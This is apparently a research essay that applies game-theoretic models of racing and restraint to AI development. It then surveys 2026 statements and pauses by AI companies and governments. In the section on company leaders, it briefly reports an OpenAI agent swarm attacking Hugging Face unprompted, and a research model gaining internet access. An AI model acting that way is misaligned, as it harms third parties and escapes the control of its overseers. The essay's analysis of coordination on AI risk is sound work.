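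The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt. A player in this region would rather deploy first than come second, which puts P above S, but would prefer that nobody deployed, which puts R above T. When a worse catastrophe enlarges the region, prisoner's dilemmas become stag hunts, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

RAND's model works the same way. If g is the expected gain from speed, (0.5 − x)(A − B), then P − S = g and R − T = c − g. The shared cost c appears only in the second difference, so danger restrains a country that thinks its rival may keep to the slower pace, but not one that is sure its rival will accelerate.

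Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, with Abraham and colleagues describing countries that have not started racing and Tan describing a race in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. But Tan is assuming that the two sides believe this, and the payoffs don't force them to. A country that has been racing can stop, and its rival may notice.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each slow down, pause or resume at any time while watching the other. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The paper compares constant racing with a strategy of restraint that keeps AI from getting too far ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium; when it is moderate, both are; and when it is high, only restraint is.

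The cancellation also depends on the second racer adding no danger of its own, since any extra danger would stay in P − S.

### How much trust a pause requires

In a stag hunt, a developer has to judge how likely its rival is to pause. Call that probability q. On average, pausing gives the developer qR + (1 − q)S and racing gives it qT + (1 − q)P. Pausing is better if

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

R − T is what the developer loses by racing against a rival that pauses, and P − S is what it loses by pausing against a rival that races. Solving for q gives the required trust, the lowest probability at which pausing becomes the better choice:

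q = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Neither RAND nor the LessWrong post with the 10% threshold calculates how sure one side must be that its rival will hold back, but the figure follows from their payoffs. In RAND's model it is g/c. If g is 2, a country must be 67% sure that its rival will keep to the slower pace when c is 3, but only 20% sure when c is 10. When c is barely above 2, where the prisoner's dilemma ends, the country must be almost certain.

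A warning shot could therefore matter a great deal. If a disaster persuaded both countries that c was 10 instead of 3, a country that saw a 40% chance of its rival holding back would switch to holding back, though one that saw a 10% chance would still accelerate. With Tan's payoffs, raising C from 50 to 100 likewise lowers the required trust from 54% to 21%.

Other stag hunts in the debate require very different amounts of trust. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a developer should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will too. The threshold is 67% under Conitzer's payoffs and 80% under Grace's. All of them chose their numbers for illustration, so these are not estimates of how far Washington must trust Beijing. But two people who agree that the race is a stag hunt can still disagree about whether a pause is realistic.

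In the LessWrong model, with W = 1 and D = −9, a developer whose rival holds back gains R − T = 10p − 1 by holding back too instead of racing. If the rival races, the developer gains P − S = (1 − p)(1 − L)/2 by racing instead of holding back, where L is the payoff from losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI.

| Probability of losing control (p) | Required trust if L = −1 | If L = −3 | If L = −9 |
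| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |

Fear of losing does not change the type of game, but it raises how much a developer must trust its rival before pausing. At a 20% risk, a developer that rates the harm of losing at 3 must be 62% sure that its rival will pause, compared with 44% if it rates the harm at 1. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe must be 80% sure. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI may therefore need very different assurances before they pause.

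### Which equilibrium is safer to choose

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare the two equilibria of a stag hunt. In a symmetrical game, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one that players reach if each chooses the best move while treating the other's two moves as equally likely. Pausing is risk dominant if the required trust is below 50%, and racing is if it is above 50%.

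Racing can be risk dominant even though both players would do better if both paused. In RAND's example, the game becomes a stag hunt once c passes 2, but pausing is not risk dominant until c passes 4. In the LessWrong model, the two thresholds are a 10% and an 18% chance of losing control. If losing the race lowers a player's payoff by 3, the second threshold rises to 25%.

### How mistrust spreads

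Required trust is calculated as if the rival had a fixed probability of racing, but the rival is making the same calculation, and its choice depends on how far it trusts the first developer. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that a small chance of meeting a committed racer, who would race whatever anyone else did, can therefore make everybody race.

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models countries deciding whether to build new weapons, each unsure how reluctant the other is to build them. To apply the model to AI developers, suppose that racing brings a developer a loss of anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that only the developer knows its own loss. Racing alone also brings a benefit of 1, and pausing alone brings a loss of 101. A developer whose loss from racing is below 1 is a committed racer, and each developer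 has a 1% chance of being one. All the others would pause if they were sure that their rival would.

A developer with a cost of 51 has a required trust of 50%, and one with a cost of 2 has a required trust of 99%. Because of the committed racers, nobody can be more than 99% sure that a rival will pause. That is not enough for developers with costs between 1 and 2, so they race as well. That means nobody can be more than 98% sure, so developers with costs between 2 and 3 race too. The same reasoning applies to each higher cost in turn until every developer races, even though there is a 98% chance that neither of the two is a committed racer. Each developer can work this out in advance and race at once.

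Fear stops spreading if enough developers would pause whatever their rival did. If costs ranged from 0 to 200 instead, nearly half of developers would have costs above 101 and would pause even against a racer. Only 1% of developers would then race, and half of those would be committed racers. Leaders who think a second racer would add a lot of danger would probably pause even against a racer, so their presence can reassure rivals who would otherwise race out of fear.

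The result also depends on how much each side knows about the other. Baliga and Sjöström show that mutual restraint can survive if each side has a fairly precise idea of the other's costs, or even if only one side's preferences are public. They contrast their model with an earlier one by Andrew Kydd, in which every state wants either war or security, and those that want security have no reason to arm if the others are rare enough. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads because states differ by small degrees, so there is always another state only slightly less willing to race than the last. Governments and companies probably do differ by degrees, but they also know more about one another than the players in the numerical example do.

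Baliga and Sjöström point out that in a game of chicken, uncertainty can instead promote peace by limiting greed, since a player who fears that its rival will race has more reason to hold back.

### Whether talking helps

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that communication is particularly difficult in a stag hunt. A developer wants its rival to pause even if it intends to race, so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to keep that promise.

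Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which messages work, even though nothing enforces them. The most reluctant developers send a friendly message, and the toughest ones, including all the committed racers, copy them. Developers in between send a hostile message. Three things can then happen:

- If both messages are hostile, both developers pause, because each has shown that it is not a committed racer.
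- If one is hostile and the other friendly, both race.
- If both are friendly, the reluctant developers pause and the toughest ones race.

Developers between the reluctant and the toughest send a hostile message despite the higher risk of a race, because they care most about matching their rival's move and the message lets them predict it. The message also identifies them, which stops fear from spreading from one developer to the next. A reluctant developer that receives a friendly message knows that its rival is either also reluctant or one of the few toughest. If committed racers are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from 100% to almost zero. The messages would have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

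Laboratory results support the main prediction. People who played a version of this game were less likely to choose strategies that lead to an arms race when they could communicate, even where the only equilibrium without communication was for both to arm. The stakes in a laboratory are tiny compared with those of an AI race, and historically, communication between rivals has both succeeded and failed. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Hitler was not sincere when he accepted limits on the German navy in 1935.

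### When developers can watch each other

Developers can also learn from what their rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each keep improving a dangerous technology until they decide to stop permanently. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The danger lasts until both have stopped. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and it can't rule out that its rival is an irrational firm that will never stop.

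In their main example, if the unit of time is a year, a disaster strikes after one year of development on average. Suppose that news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. The payoffs, in multiples of the firm's current annual profit, are:

- 10 if both firms stop at once (R)
- 5.45 if the rival stops at once and the firm races on until it finds out (T)
- 1.18 if neither ever stops (P)
- 0.74 if the firm stops and the rival never does (S)

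This is a stag hunt, and the formula for required trust gives 9%. Fudenberg and Koh express the same threshold as odds. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below 9%, neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, but neither will risk stopping first. Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out. If each is 50% sure that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. The thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous that the outcome when both firms stop is worth more than eight times the outcome when both carry on.

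Faster news does not always help. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow. But a firm also loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, which raises T. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, both firms may stop at once. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting for proof becomes too tempting and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm will stop first. Even with instant news, each firm needs to see about a 5% chance that the other is rational. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if trust is low, although these figures depend on the example.

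In this model, greater danger shortens the race because firms can escape the danger by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. A firm then weighs the profit from further progress against only the extra danger it would bring. Suppose the annual rate of disaster rises by 0.1 for each year of development, and the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. If the rate is already 0.1, the firm stops unless progress raises its profits by more than 50% a year. If the rate is already 0.9, the firm expects disaster soon anyway, so it continues if progress raises its profits by just over 10% a year.

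In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, existing AI also remains dangerous during a pause, but safety research continues and eventually catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can therefore expect a safer future if they wait, and greater danger gives them more reason to wait.

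## When the leader and the follower face different incentives

Most of the tables so far give both developers the same payoffs and an even chance of winning, but in a real race one of them is usually ahead. The leader may be able to slow down and still win, while the follower may have no way to catch up except by cutting corners. A single symmetrical table can then mislead, because the two developers may be playing different games.

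### How a lead buys caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presented the first formal model of this problem. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − h if another team's AI works, where h measures the enmity between them and a value of 1 makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

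Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It then expects a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − h) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − Δ > s(1 − h), which means that s > Δ/h

To stay in front, the leader has to limit its safety to its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/h. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.5 reduces that chance to 50%. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety in either case.

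Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be. The figures below follow from their formulas if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, h = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
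| Two teams, h = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, h = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams usually make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of where the teams stand. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would make any difference. But if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

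The finding about knowledge depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so that a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing a win. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and ease off, or find they are level and cut corners on safety. If luck matters enough, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

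A leader that doesn't know it is ahead can also behave like a follower. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

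Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop that restriction, and they replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine what two states do:

- the capability gap between them, which is 0 when they are level
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything
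- the cost of uncontrolled AI, C, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ

The losing state gets 1 − W if there is no catastrophe, and both states get −C if there is one. Roussel and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and at zero if the winner paused. They call the pause a moratorium, but a state that pauses can still win, so the pause is closer to the slower pace in RAND's model than to a complete halt.

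Take W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the states are level and both do the same thing, each has a 50% chance of winning. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by about 4.5, which raises its chance to 81.8% and leaves its rival with 18.2%. Against a rival that pauses, a state expects 0.5 from pausing and 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing, so pausing is better when C is above about 1.6. Against a rival that races, the comparison is between

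- pausing, 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C
- racing, 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C

Here pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, each state does best by matching the other, so the game is a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust".

When one state is ahead, each has its own pair of thresholds. These are the values of C that lead to each outcome:

| Capability gap | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
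| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |
| 0.4 | Never | Never | Below 4.09 | Above 4.09 |

A small lead can be worse than none. Suppose that C is 2. If two states are level, they are in a stag hunt and could both pause. If one has a lead of 0.1, both are certain to race, because the follower gains by racing even if the leader pauses, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore it. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to pause even if the follower races. The trust game disappears once the lead passes about 0.13.

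The payoffs at a gap of 0.2 show why the two states behave differently. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader is in a harmony game, so it does better to pause whatever the follower does. The follower is in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the leader still prefers a 62% chance of a safe win to joining the race. The chance of catastrophe is about 6% if only the follower races, compared with 15% if both do.

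The follower gains only 0.09 by racing, but the leader loses 0.37 as a result. The leader could therefore make both better off by giving the follower something worth more than 0.09 to stop. Stafford and Trager reached a similar conclusion in a study inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), they found that a leader has reason to share some technology with a follower if the follower agrees to leave the race and the two are not too close in capability.

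Reducing the winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7, two level states both pause once C exceeds 5.9 instead of 8.9. Raising σ to 0.2 has a larger effect, lowering that threshold to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ measures how easily luck can overturn a lead.

The 15% figure matters in two ways, because the model assumes that a state that takes more risk also moves faster. If racing carried a 30% risk, level states would need a C of only 0.6 to pause against a rival that paused, but a C of 21 to pause against a rival that raced, because the racer would be so likely to win. The second threshold would be lower if taking more risk added little speed.

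### Followers that give up and followers that gamble

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower never gives up, however far behind it is. But at a gap of 0.5 and a C of 2, its expected gain from racing is less than 0.01, and that figure leaves out the effort involved. If even a small amount were subtracted for effort, the follower would give up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, describes followers that do hold back. In this model, states learn over time how to make a technology safer and must decide when to deploy it. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower cuts corners on safety, and the danger falls if it catches up. A follower within reach of the leader is dangerous in both models, but the models differ on one that has almost no chance.

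Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players tended to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it. Leaders tended to be more careful, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment can't show how people would behave if a follower's gamble could ruin everyone.

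In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, a follower can sometimes race to catch up without adding to the danger. The leader may gain by waiting for it if the leader expects both firms to hold back once they are level. If the leader expects the follower to keep going, waiting would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, waiting and then racing is worth about 1.5% less to the leader than racing at once. A leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing in either case, because the research would take too long to catch up.

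### Rivals that disagree about the danger

Two states can also face different games because they hold different beliefs. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states put the same value on C and leave unequal beliefs to later work, but their payoffs show what would happen. Suppose the states are level, A thinks C is 1, and B thinks it is 2. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
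| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.45 |
| **A races** | 0.57, −0.06 | 0.28, 0.13 |

A is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever B does. B is in a stag hunt and would pause if A did. Since B knows that A will race, B races too, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, as in RAND's model when two governments assess the danger differently.

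B has a strong interest in changing A's mind. It could try to persuade A that C is above 1.59, which would put both states in a stag hunt. It could also offer A a concession that A would lose by racing. A gains only 0.07 by racing alone, while B would gain 0.37 if both paused, so a bargain could benefit both.

The outcome for two level states depends on both beliefs:

| | B puts C below 1.59 | B puts C between 1.59 and 8.86 | B puts C above 8.86 |
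| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A puts C below 1.59** | Both race | Both race | A races, B pauses |
| **A puts C between 1.59 and 8.86** | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| **A puts C above 8.86** | A pauses, B races | Both pause | Both pause |

A very worried state can get both sides to hold back if its rival is moderately worried, because the rival knows the very worried state will pause and so has no reason to race. If the rival is not worried, it races alone, and the worried state gets the outcome it feared. This assumes that each state knows what the other believes. If B puts C at 2 but is unsure about A, its required trust is 79%, so it races if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-five chance that A will race.

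*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of about 10% to 25%, and their companies have kept developing AI. Roussel and colleagues fix the probability and vary the cost instead, but disagreement about either can put one rival in a prisoner's dilemma and the other in a stag hunt.

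Rivals may also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose AI is the problem, which is the source of the "saviour premium" that Tan describes. This disagreement can also change the game. In the LessWrong model with the 10% threshold, where W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, suppose each state puts the risk from its own AI at 5% and the risk from its rival's at 20%. T, R, P and S are then 0.5, 0, −1.05 and −2.6 for both states, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The states can't both be right about whose AI is safer. If each averaged its two estimates and put the risk from either AI at 12.5%, T would fall to −0.25 and both would be in a stag hunt.

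## What rival developers and governments say and do about restraint

Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed slower progress in AI. Their agreement is weak evidence of which game they are playing, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken all prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P) and could sincerely ask for it. The agreement is evidence only against deadlock, a game in which developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

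A leader who says "we would stop if everyone stopped" could mean that the company would sign an agreement that binds everyone. Nobody could race alone under such an agreement, so the choice is between R and P, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would sign too. Or the leader may mean that the company would stop once its rivals had stopped, even if it were free to carry on and win. Only a player who prefers R to T would do that. To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, we need to know whether a developer would still race if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

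| What a developer might truthfully say | Comparison | Games it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We would all be better off if everyone stopped." | R > P | All except deadlock |
| "We won't stop while our rivals carry on." | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
| "If our rivals had stopped, we would stop without being forced to." | R > T | Stag hunt, harmony |
| "We would carry on even if our rivals had stopped." | T > R | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock |

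A developer's statements about restraint are weak evidence, because they take little effort to make and every developer gains if they persuade a rival to hold back. Actions that lose a company time or money are better evidence, but the reason for them matters. If a company pauses because its own model misbehaved, while its rivals carry on, that is some evidence of how it compares holding back alone (S) with everyone racing (P), but not of what it would do if its rivals stopped.

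### What company leaders have said

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that society and alignment research could keep up, as Scientific American reported. They wanted laboratories to be able to check that rivals around the world had slowed or stopped, and that no "bad actor" was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic also warned that a company that slowed alone could make things worse if less cautious developers kept going, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) explains. These statements put mutual restraint (R) above a race (P), and a race above slowing alone (S). In a stag hunt, a developer would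 want to check on its rivals before pausing, and it would want the same in a prisoner's dilemma if it hoped for an enforceable agreement.

By September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that many researchers there believed AI could kill everyone, and put the risk within the next decade at more than 10% (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

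In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and he expected coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

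Amodei was therefore describing a version of R in which the leaders stay ahead, which is attractive to a company near the front. His description leaves open what Anthropic would do if every rival slowed down and it could extend its lead.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to answering in an interview with Fortune magazine. Oreskovic reports that he called a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable and said developers should not push capabilities much further without more progress on understanding and controlling their models. If "unacceptable" means that he would rather not build such an AI even if nobody else were building it, he puts R above T at a 10% risk. By the LessWrong formula, he would then have to think catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But he may only have meant that OpenAI should reduce the risk while it continued development.

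Altman did not make all of this depend on his rivals. He said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he too distinguished pacing from stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*, 2026). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei within hours (Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026).

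In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons for continuing were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe it could not be built safely, "we would stop".

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would disappear if they had stopped too, but his other two reasons would remain. This suggests that he would not want a complete halt even if every rival observed it, which puts T above R. He may even prefer mutual racing to such a halt, as in deadlock. His promise to stop if safety proved impossible does not depend on what rivals do, which fits a harmony game, so the game changes as the danger rises, as it does in Conitzer's model.

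Amodei wants a legal speed limit rather than a halt, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with rules on testing and risk assessment. A developer can want such a law in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because it would also bind rivals.

Much therefore depends on Amodei's belief that careful developers can make the risks "very small". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The AI Futures Project forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If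 talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is a stag hunt strategy, in which a player pauses if its rival will and races only if its rival won't.

### What companies have done

OpenAI has paused some of its work at least twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

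In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests.

These decisions set OpenAI back while its rivals were free to carry on, which counts against the view that racing is always a developer's best reply. For a few weeks, at least, OpenAI behaved as if S were above P. But it gave up little. The longer of the two pauses lasted two weeks, and by November OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the newsletter *AI #195*. A developer can pause that briefly without leaving the race, and may move faster afterwards.

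The pauses also did not depend on anyone else. OpenAI paused because of faults in its own models and containment, and resumed without requiring anything of Anthropic or Google. The episode shows that a developer will accept a small delay to avoid a specific danger it has seen, but not whether OpenAI would give up a chance to win if its rivals had stopped.

The nearest thing to one company matching another's restraint came in September, when Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators. A company that admits them gives up some secrecy, but if both companies do so, each will find it easier to trust the other. A player in a stag hunt has good reason to make such an offer. However, a company can keep this commitment without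 slowing down.

Amodei thinks restraint can also benefit the company that practises it. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that adopts a safety practice attracts recruits, customers and good publicity, and its competitors copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If he is right, S is higher than it looks, and a developer might choose some forms of caution without any assurance about its rivals. The effect is probably strongest for practices that slow a company only a little. A company that gave up self-improving AI altogether could lose the customers and recruits that make restraint worthwhile.

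No company's rivals have ever all stopped, so none has had to show whether it would stop too. The law may also have prevented companies from arranging a joint pause. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and Constantin reports that Amodei wants a waiver from American antitrust law. The lack of a joint pause so far is therefore poor evidence that companies would refuse one.

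### The sceptical reading

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, took the September statements seriously but doubted that much would come of them. Martin, a former Treasury official, thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

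Taken literally, this describes a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company does better by racing even if it is assured that its rival will hold back. If the companies lack only that assurance, then each prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing while its rival holds back (T).

Martin's account of the companies' incentives is better evidence for a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the calls to slow down, and AI investment may make up as much as 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a real slowdown could hurt the whole economy. A company that kept going after its rivals stopped could take their customers and investors, which raises T whether or not its leaders fear AI. Executives who privately prefer R to T might still answer to shareholders who do not.

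Other critics doubt that the leaders are afraid. Trent calls pacing a "moat" that protects the companies already in front. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale days before the June post, and Fortune (2026) also noted the timing.

A leading company would gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in place, so it could sincerely want one without believing in the danger. But warning that a product might kill people is unlikely to attract investors, and Martin notes that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale. A long delay would be costly, so it would be stronger evidence of concern than another essay. The sceptics also have a simpler explanation for the pauses than fear of losing control, since a company that lets its agents attack other firms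 can expect lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI could have had both motives, and its actions don't show whether it did.

### What governments have said and done

The American government's official language favours winning. The law firm Skadden (2025) summarises the White House's July 2025 plan, *Winning the AI Race*, as an effort to secure American domination of AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president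 praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

A government that wants domination for its own sake would prefer racing alone (T) to mutual restraint (R), and would talk about winning. But a government that would gladly stop alongside China would also talk about winning if it expected China to race whatever happened. Talk of winning, like talk of restraint, therefore doesn't reliably show which outcome a government prefers.

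Around the time he announced the companies' accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although his summit with Xi Jinping had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, both sides would gain from mutual restraint if they could secure it, so a government has some reason to explore cooperation. Refusing makes sense for a government that would rather both sides race than both hold back, as in the game called deadlock, or for one that is convinced China would cheat.

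The White House had nevertheless taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline makes accidents less dangerous without slowing anyone down, so a government could want one in any of the three games.

China's official texts are just as mixed. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for AI to remain under human control and objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' development. Both texts predate the current alarm about self-improvement, and neither addresses what China would do if the United States stopped.

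The objection to exclusive groups suggests how China might view a slowdown on American terms. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. A pause that preserved the American lead might give the United States a very high R. For China, the same pause could mean accepting second place, and it might prefer P if it thought it could catch up by racing. The two governments could then be playing different games even if they agreed about the danger.

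### When each side misjudges the other

A similar question arose about nuclear weapons in the 1980s, when most game theorists treated the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that each superpower would most like to be armed while the other disarmed. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) tested that assumption with survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and with a review of both governments' declarations. It found that each side ranked mutual disarmament first but believed the other most wanted to be the only one armed, which Plous called a "perceptual dilemma".

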